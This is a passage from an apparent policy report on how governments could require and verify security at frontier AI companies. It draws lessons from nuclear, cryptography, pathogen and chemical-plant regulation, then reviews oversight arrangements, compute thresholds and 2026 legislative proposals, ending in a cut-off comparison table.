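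The NRC is now relaxing its rules. In April 2026 its commissioners voted that by 2028 the agency would watch plants run the mock attacks instead of leading them itself, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Inspectors will no longer rate results "effective" or "ineffective", and routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, argued that plants know their own buildings best and that both sides learn more when the exercises aren't graded. The NRC will still choose the targets and keep the right to approve the scenarios, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Even so, letting plants help plan the attacks makes the test easier.

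In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed further changes, which would replace many detailed requirements with broader goals and reduce random drug tests for most workers. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates savings of $45 million to $52 million a year, about half a million dollars for each US reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defenses. The proposal comes from an executive order meant to speed up nuclear construction. AI companies are under at least as much pressure to build quickly, so a security level written into law for them could be weakened in the same way.

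### How far the comparison applies to AI

According to Nevo, security at AI companies is weak because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. Mitch and colleagues give the same reason for regulating nuclear plants, but they note that AI differs in having little record of private security failures causing great harm. An agency writing a design basis threat for AI would therefore have to rely more on judgment.

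The comparison between nuclear technology and AI fails most clearly over physical material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes an industry to make. The US government could therefore publish a general account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, days after Hiroshima, and still keep its lead for four years. Guards can also weigh plutonium to see whether any is missing, and international inspectors check civilian nuclear programs the same way. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft.

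The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union know-how, which is comparable to algorithmic insights in AI, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb and the means to make more. The thief would still need advanced chips to run the model, and these are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Governments can control chips because they are physical and few companies can make them, though large states already have many.

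In 1946 Congress gave a civilian agency control of a nuclear program the state had already built and paid for, and in 1954 it let private companies take part. With AI, private companies came first, so a government that wanted a monopoly would have to take it from owners who could sue, demand compensation or move some of their work abroad, a kind of takeover with no real precedent in nuclear history.

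The bomb had a single customer, the US government, which did not care whether it could be sold, while more than a billion people use AI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret military program suits a weapon with one purpose but not a technology whose value comes from wide use. They also think a secret AI program would destroy public trust, and they blame nuclear power's unpopularity partly on its association with the bomb. They would prefer something like the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian. This is a good argument against secrecy about goals and risks but a weaker one against guarding model weights, and Chessen and Martell themselves want the most expensive models protected from theft.

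Funding has also shifted from government to private companies. In 1942, only a government could pay for the bomb. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US output in its peak year, a share that Chessen and Martell equate to about $100 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the entire project cost something over $30 billion, about a third of the price of the private data center campus planned at Paducah. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced plans to invest a total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers. That is about 2% of US output, though some of the money goes abroad or to ordinary computing. The Pentagon's request for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure is less than 1% of the four companies' planned total.

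## How have states controlled cryptography, dangerous pathogens and chemicals?

Companies and universities were already working with cryptography, dangerous pathogens and industrial chemicals when the US government imposed most of its controls, as they are now with AI but were not with nuclear technology. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, is the closest match to AI because the state was trying to restrict knowledge and software, which anyone can copy. Most of those controls failed. Controls on pathogens and chemicals apply to physical things in known places and have held up better, though Congress let the chemical rules lapse in 2023.

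### Pressure on cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography. Then banks and computer companies began to need it, and academics took an interest. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. This worried the NSA, which protects US government communications but also breaks foreign codes. It did not want other countries to adopt codes it could not read.

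In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break the arms-export laws. The NSA said the employee had acted alone. That October, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman still presented two students' work, doing so himself because a prosecution could have ended the students' careers. The next year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas would be unconstitutional.

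The government also tried secrecy orders under a 1951 law that lets it forbid patent applicants to disclose an invention, even one made entirely with private money. In 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and to a group of private inventors who had designed a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months. The law is still in force, but it applies only to patent applicants, so a researcher who publishes a paper without seeking a patent avoids it.

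In 1981, a committee of academics and NSA staff recommended a milder arrangement in which researchers would voluntarily send drafts to the agency, and it could request changes but not require them. Some researchers sent drafts, but open research in cryptography kept growing.

Secrecy had already failed to contain the central idea, public-key cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked it out by 1973 and kept it classified, but academics in California and Massachusetts rediscovered it within about four years.

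### Export limits and the Clipper chip

Export limits lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. From 1992, officials quickly approved ordinary software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion.

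In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 computers and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephone encryption. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt calls strongly, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authorization could obtain both halves and decrypt calls. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data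 identifying its key. A user could try false data until some passed the check, then make encrypted calls that police couldn't use the stored key to decrypt. Few people outside government bought the devices, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

The government also loosened its export limits on encryption. Foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies could not export, and free programs such as Phil Zimmermann's PGP spread over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. A federal court ruled in 1996 that an encryption program's source code is speech. Officials moved commercial encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department that year, and in January 2000 they allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single review.

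The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products by several years, which had some value for an agency that reads foreign messages. American companies lost sales and had to maintain two versions of their software. Support for the weak version remained after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade encryption and then break it.

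### The dispute of December 2026

AI has reopened this argument. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

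The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says any further work would go through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Nobody has reported a legal order. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. Security levels matter here because that reason for a pause would largely disappear if the companies could reliably keep secrets from a top state. Because they can't, an agency concerned with theft tried to decide what they research, which is a directing role.

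The public learned of all this in a confusing order. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces the first rumors to November 25, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly keeping major cryptographic discoveries to themselves. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The main attack in those papers needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Some readers concluded that the secrecy had caused needless panic.

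But the NSA was worried about a different discovery, which remains unpublished. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery "is new" and "is valid", though not an immediate danger, HeadTopics reports. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

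Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

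The statement does not announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, took it as apparent confirmation that the companies are still running encryption tests. That reading is reasonable, because the companies defend such tests as a way to learn what a model can do before release. But they could be testing new models without pursuing the most dangerous line of work, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

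The companies' defense drew on the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and favors careful disclosure of dangerous findings, with time to fix the affected systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

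The evidence for the second point is good. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, much as American academics repeated GCHQ's secret work. But a rival that steals an attack gets it sooner than one that has to discover it, and those months matter a lot while everybody is replacing their encryption. A short pause could therefore be useful if defenders use the time. A pause is unlikely to give them much more time than the leading companies' head start over the best open models, which is only some months.

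The NSA is also an awkward choice of supervisor, because a weakness that endangers American banks may help the agency read foreign messages. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key for a national encryption standard, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. It also helped strengthen the standard against an attack that academics did not discover until around 1990. This time the agency warned the public, which counts in its favor, but outsiders can't check how it balances protecting American systems with reading foreign messages when the requests are secret.

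### Biosafety levels

To decide what safeguards laboratory work with microbes needs, US health agencies sort it into four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) according to how dangerous the microbe is, how it spreads and what people are doing with it. Anthropic loosely modeled the levels in its first safety policy on these.

| Level | Typical microbe | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, gloves, handwashing |
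| BSL-2 | Salmonella | Limited access; ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors; air flows inward; staff handle live samples in cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola | Isolated zone; sealed cabinets or full suits with their own air supply; staff shower on leaving |

These levels mainly guard against accidents. An air-fed suit protects a researcher from Ebola but doesn't stop them from stealing a vial. Preventing accidents can even conflict with preventing theft, because a sign on the door naming the microbe helps both firefighters and thieves. A BSL number is therefore not comparable to a RAND security level, which describes protection against theft. The biosafety manual is advisory, though funding rules and other regulations often require laboratories to follow it.

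### The select agent program

A separate US scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program, aims to prevent theft of dangerous microbes and toxins. It grew out of a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private supplier. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors could charge Harris only with fraud in placing the order. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers, but not possession, of a list of the most dangerous microbes and toxins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who holds or uses a listed agent.

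A university or company that wants to keep one of the roughly 60 listed agents must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It must write a security plan, keep an inventory, report any loss or theft, and admit inspectors, who may come unannounced. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and repeats the check at least every three years. The law lists the grounds for refusal, including serious criminal convictions and illegal drug use. Staff do not have to be American, but the law bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

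So the state already vets the staff of private laboratories because of what those laboratories hold, without owning them or choosing their research.

However, a database check will not flag a dangerous person who has a clean record. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could bring charges. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with legitimate access to a government laboratory. In 2012 officials created a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents, including Ebola and anthrax. Employers must now judge whether each person is suitable before granting access to these agents, and must keep monitoring that person afterwards. The state supplies records but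 leaves most of the judgment about character to the employer.

No publicly known attack has used an agent stolen from a registered laboratory since the program took its present form. Such attacks were also very rare before then, so this is only weak evidence that the rules work. Accidents have continued. In 2014 dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. The next year the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had been sending live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories for more than a decade. Everyone thought the samples were dead, and dead anthrax is exempt from the rules. Rules that depend on what a laboratory holds fail if the laboratory is wrong about what it holds, and rules that depend on an AI model's capabilities would fail in the same way if the company underestimated those capabilities.

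Both accidents happened at government laboratories. The CDC helps run the program that inspects its own laboratories, an arrangement that Congress's auditors objected to in 2017.

Research also became more expensive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that each published paper on the agents they studied took two to five times as much funding after the new laws. Some of that increase may not be due to the rules, because a large increase in funding after 2001 paid for buildings and drew in beginners.

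The program has little control over knowledge. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between mammals through the air. The board reversed itself after months of argument, and both papers were published in 2012. Cryptographers had much the same dispute in the 1970s, and it also ended in publication. AI model weights have something in common with both pathogen samples and papers. They are stored on particular machines, as a sample is stored in a particular freezer, but a thief can copy them as easily as a paper.

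### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program was a direct response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to HSToday. Officials feared that terrorists would steal chemicals to make a weapon or release a toxic cloud from a plant. The rules took effect in 2007 and covered more than 300 chemicals.

A site that held more than a set quantity of any of these had to report it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided which sites were high-risk and put each of those in one of four tiers. The other sites had little more to do. Murray (2023), writing as the CISA official in charge, reports in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency screened more than 40,000 sites and judged 3,200 of them (8%) to be high-risk.

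High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards, including ones for deterring theft, controlling access and protecting computers, with stricter expectations in the higher tiers. The standards set goals and let the owner choose the methods. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals for research. Requiring a fence would make no sense on an open campus, but locks on the building would meet the goal. Each site wrote its own security plan, and officials reviewed the plan and inspected the site. A site could also leave the program by holding less of the chemical, which reduced both the danger and the paperwork.

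Staff vetting was simpler for chemicals than for pathogens. According to CISA, anyone who might have direct access to the dangerous chemicals had to pass a check against the government's terrorist database. By July 2023 the agency was checking about 9,000 names a month.

Owners increased security measures at their sites by almost 60%, according to a Department of Homeland Security figure reported in Bulk Transporter, a trade magazine. CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and Murray reports that inspectors found gaps in more than a third of them, which the owners then had to fix. But CISA didn't update its guidance on computer security for more than a decade, and some owners told reviewers that it no longer applied to them. It is unknown whether any of this prevented an attack. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which of the security regimes they studied, including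 CFATS, protects best.

The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had passed a renewal almost unanimously, and the industry's main trade groups wanted one. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the lapse largely to one senator's objection. CISA can no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or enforce their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. It still offers voluntary advice.

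Four months into the lapse, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, and that companies had granted or refused access to about 36,000 people without checking them for terrorist ties. Murray added that the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among them. This seems overstated, because the checks had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since they began in late 2015. If the total was exactly ten, that is about one every nine months, so a four-month period would more likely than not include none. The agency was checking more people by 2023 than at the start, which makes Murray's guess more plausible but still uncertain.

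In September 2026, with the program still lapsed, GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that the government instead offer companies voluntary checks against the terrorist database. This would restore the one service that companies can't perform themselves, since they have no access to the database, but it would not show the government where the chemicals are.

### What should trigger the state's involvement?

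| Case | What triggers the controls | Who owns the work | Who vets staff | Who inspects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Publishing, patenting or exporting strong encryption | Companies, universities, individuals | Nobody, outside classified work | Nobody; officials reviewed products before export | Most limits gone by 2000; dispute reopened in 2026 |
| Pathogens | Holding a listed microbe or toxin | Universities, companies, governments | The FBI checks records; employers judge suitability for the top tier | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Still in force; research costs more; accidents continue |
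| Chemicals | Holding more than a set quantity of a listed chemical | Mostly companies | CISA, against the terrorist database | CISA | Better security at many sites; lapsed in 2023 |

The pathogen and chemical rules both start from the dangerous material on a site, not from a security level, and set the required protection accordingly. An AI law built the same way would base the state's involvement on what a model can do. The model's owner would then have to provide SL4 or SL5 protection, with help where necessary, and could not escape the law by keeping its security poor.

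Inspectors can weigh a tank of chlorine, but they can discover a model's abilities only by testing it, sometimes long after training. CFATS offers a partial solution. It used the quantity of chemicals on site as a crude test of which facilities had to report, then reviewed those facilities more closely to decide which had to do more. AI regulation could similarly use the computing power used in training as a first threshold, then capability tests to identify the few models that need state-backed protection. The threshold would need regular revision. The 40-bit limit on encryption stayed in place until a student could break it in an afternoon, and AI training methods are improving quickly enough to make a fixed limit obsolete much sooner.

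Vetting would need the most adaptation, because neither program provides the counterintelligence checks that SL5 calls for.

The requirement would also have to last. Murray notes that chemical companies used to plan their security budgets years ahead because they expected the rules to continue. An AI company is unlikely to pay for SL5 buildings and chips if it thinks a single senator might end the requirement before they are finished.

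## How could governments oversee AI companies that run their own development?

A government can set conditions on an AI company's work, or check whether the company keeps its promises, while leaving it in charge of its own staff, models and data centers. Mitch and colleagues designed four such arrangements after studying how the United States enforces security rules in other industries. They counted seven sets of rules, though one of their tables lists eight, covering nuclear and chemical plants, the electric grid, medical records, payment cards and several kinds of government contractor. They also reviewed existing research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

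Their evidence is better on old industries than on AI. Few of their interviewees worked at an AI company at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was settling in. Three of the four arrangements are hypothetical, but parts of the fourth, voluntary collaboration, already exist. CISA, for example, has run exercises with the AI industry on responding to cyberattacks.

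### Why security rules fail

Mitch and colleagues found that companies complied less when any of the four parts of a working regime was weak: the institution in charge, the requirements, verification or enforcement.

Overseers need both legal power and enough staff. For years, some electric utilities did not fully follow an industry body's voluntary standards for the grid, until Congress gave that body the power to penalize them in 2005. The federal office that protects medical records has legal power but too few staff. It oversees more than a million organizations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while data breaches rose sharply. AI should be easier to supervise, because there are only a few frontier developers.

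Requirements can prescribe exact measures or set a goal and let the company choose how to meet it. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that exact rules were easier to follow. Others found them too rigid, and one expert warned that companies complete the checklist and assume they are secure. Goals suit a fast-moving field better, but someone has to judge each company's plan, and a regulator may lack the expertise to do so.

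Verification seems to matter most. The Pentagon once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment. This experience counts against the draft SL5 standard's plan to let a company's own security officer accredit its buildings.

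Regulators punish less often than their powers allow. They usually give a company time to fix a problem and save fines for serious, repeated or deliberate violations.

### Government-enforced standards

The strictest of the four arrangements would require Congress to pass a law giving CAISI, under a new name, the power to set and enforce security standards for developers of high-risk models. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions.

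A developer would first register its model and report how many arithmetic operations it used in training. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would fall into the top tier. Between 10^23 and 10^26, the developer would face basic requirements and a yearly audit, and below 10^23 it could certify itself. These thresholds are only examples. The lowest tier has no minimum, so a real law would need one to spare students and small firms.

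A top-tier developer would then assess its own weaknesses and write a security plan for the regulator to review, approve and inspect. After that it would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send in a risk report every quarter. Teams from the NSA or CISA could attack its systems to test them, and employees could report violations in confidence.

A company that failed an inspection would typically get 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days to fix a moderate one. Fines would start at $100,000 for offenses such as late reports. For systemic failures, they would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. It might well pay the fines to stay ahead of a rival, so the regulator's power to halt training or deployment matters more. That power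 also gives a regulator with a securing role some of the authority of a directing one, though only after repeated or severe violations.

### Authorization for federal use

The government can also set conditions as a customer, without a new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and procurement officials would write it into contracts. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, would run the scheme.

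FedRAMP would first decide how sensitive the intended use is. The developer would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and, if it passed, receive an authorization lasting perhaps two years. The developer would then have to scan for weaknesses, report incidents and undergo new checks after major changes to the model. If it failed to fix a problem, it would have its authorization suspended or revoked and lose the government's business.

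The required security level depends on the data the agency will give the model. Personnel records require SL1 to SL3, law enforcement data requires SL4, and Secret or Top Secret material requires SL5. A developer can avoid these requirements by not selling to the government, or reduce them by selling only for less sensitive uses. FedRAMP has also struggled to keep up with applications for cloud services, and some agencies have used unapproved services in the meantime.

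### Industry certification and voluntary help

In a third arrangement, the developers would found a consortium to write standards and certify members. Government officials could attend its committees but not vote. To be certified, a member would register its model, assess itself and pass an outside audit. A committee would then decide on certification and publish the result. Membership would be voluntary, but members would agree to obey the consortium's rulings. A member that broke the rules could lose its certificate, and the consortium could publish the reasons.

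This follows the example of the payment card companies, which all lose money when one of them is careless. AI developers depend on each other less. If a spy steals one company's model, its competitors may even benefit because that company falls behind. Mitch and colleagues also point out that industry bodies in other sectors have relied on powers that governments gave them, and AI companies lack such powers.

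A July 2026 plan could supply those powers. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and give industry a role in setting standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a broadly similar plan that week.

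The fourth arrangement is voluntary collaboration, with no common requirements and no penalties. Companies would ask for threat intelligence, attack tests or help with vetting, and agencies would provide what they could under existing or new powers. The government would also write technical standards that anyone could use. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures that RAND had listed for SL2 to SL4 with the main existing standards and found no detailed standard for several of them, including limits on how fast data can leave the network.

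Governments that want to help AI companies with security may not be able to do it well. Government red teams were already short of staff when the study appeared, and CISA's had just lost people to budget cuts. One industry expert complained that agencies send companies technical details they could find themselves, but too little information about which states are targeting them.

### How RAND rated the four

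| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments about legal power, coverage and incentives, not measured results, and some are debatable. Mitch and colleagues rate the burden of industry certification as low in this comparison but "moderate" in a more detailed one. They also concede that industry experts might choose better measures than a regulator would.

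Of the four arrangements, only government-enforced standards received a rating that includes defense against states across the whole frontier industry, but the goals for their top tier correspond to SL3 and SL4. SL5 appears only in the scheme for federal use, where it applies to companies that choose to handle the government's most sensitive data, so none of the four would make every leading developer reach SL5.

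But a law could combine these approaches by requiring a security level and obliging agencies to provide the vetting and intelligence that companies need to reach it.

### Duties that grow with computing power

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how light duties on companies could gradually become strict ones. Each duty would start with a company reporting to the government and end with the government checking or deciding.

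| Subject | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the government of a large training run | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval |
| Security | Describe the protections in place | Meet stricter standards, with intelligence agencies' help at the high end of SL4 and at SL5 |
| Data centers | Report large sites and large foreign computing jobs | Provide anonymized usage reports, and eventually admit inspectors |
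| Release | Share the company's own safety tests | Undergo independent tests, and eventually wait for permission |

Companies that refused could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips. This threat is more convincing than a fine because nobody can train a frontier model without those chips. The later stages amount to licensing. Deciding who may train a model could remain a securing role if the regulator looked only at protection against theft, but Belfield wants it to consider the model's dangers too, which is a directing role.

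The duties apply above a threshold of computing power, initially 10^26 operations. Belfield considers capability a more direct trigger, but a company knows how much computing power it will use before it trains a model and often learns the model's capabilities only afterwards. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few of the newest models.

Computing thresholds become less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving about every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and fall below even an unchanged threshold. Raising the threshold keeps the rules focused on the leading companies, but dangerous abilities then fall outside the rules sooner. Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency would weaken the scheme.

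Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies instead, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. They argue that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from several models, the software around them and the computing power used to run them, so the training of any one model is a poor measure of risk. Regulating the company suits automated research particularly well. It also suits security, because spies can steal from a company between training runs. But a rule for large companies could miss a small one that makes a dangerous model cheaply.

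### What the companies propose

OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, takes a milder position. It asks Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution and, once CAISI has enough experts, to require it to test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

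Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and face penalties for breaking the rules. OpenAI does not name a security level. Its blueprint gives unusual attention to AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI calls potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. Developers would share measurements of this speedup with CAISI, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine those measurements, the company's security and its internal use of powerful models.

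Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

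Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that having AI companies pay their evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Companies in other industries also pay their auditors, so this may be tolerable if the government can remove bad ones. Private auditors also don't know the secret techniques that a credible test of SL5 security would have to include.

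### Bills in Congress

The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, is stronger than either company's proposal in some respects. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as the developers grow. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework that covers the security of its weights, and pass a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a government-licensed verifier who can see its records at any time.

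The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including its internal use, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Ordinary work would need no prior permission. Officials could raise the act's thresholds by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them as methods improve.

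Other bills rely on different agencies. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program before deployment and hand over code and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before deployment. Outside testing also creates a security risk, because the weights could be stolen from any agency that holds a copy.

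In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

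### Too little or too much?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that these proposals omit the most important requirement, that a developer's safety practices be good enough for the risks. An audit against a company's own framework can confirm only that the company kept its promises, which it can weaken. ARI wants the government to set the standards and to carry out inspections at first, with private inspectors taking over as a market for them develops. That September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

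The criticism is fair to the companies' proposals but slightly too harsh on the Frontier Act. Under that act, officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The act does set a standard, but it is vague enough that two verifiers could apply it very differently.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes further and calls for public licensing. It argues that insurance and lawsuits work only when someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms, such as the theft of a model's weights.

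Critics on the other side worry that oversight would slow development. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model in July, the investor David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said that America was "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models. Eastland and Cook report no estimate of how much delay approval would cause. The worry is reasonable for a license that takes months, but much weaker for security rules, because being ahead does little good if a rival can steal the technology.

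The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The administration has opposed even modest state rules. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

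### One company under each scheme

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has spent $15 billion on AI over three years. Its security is around SL3. It begins training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and tests partway through suggest the model could replace its entire research staff. The company plans to use the model internally for six months before selling it.

| Scheme | Duties when training begins | What the test result changes | Who could stop the work |
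|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Top tier: approved security plan aimed at SL3 to SL4, inspections, government attack tests | Nothing automatic | The regulator, for repeated or severe security violations |
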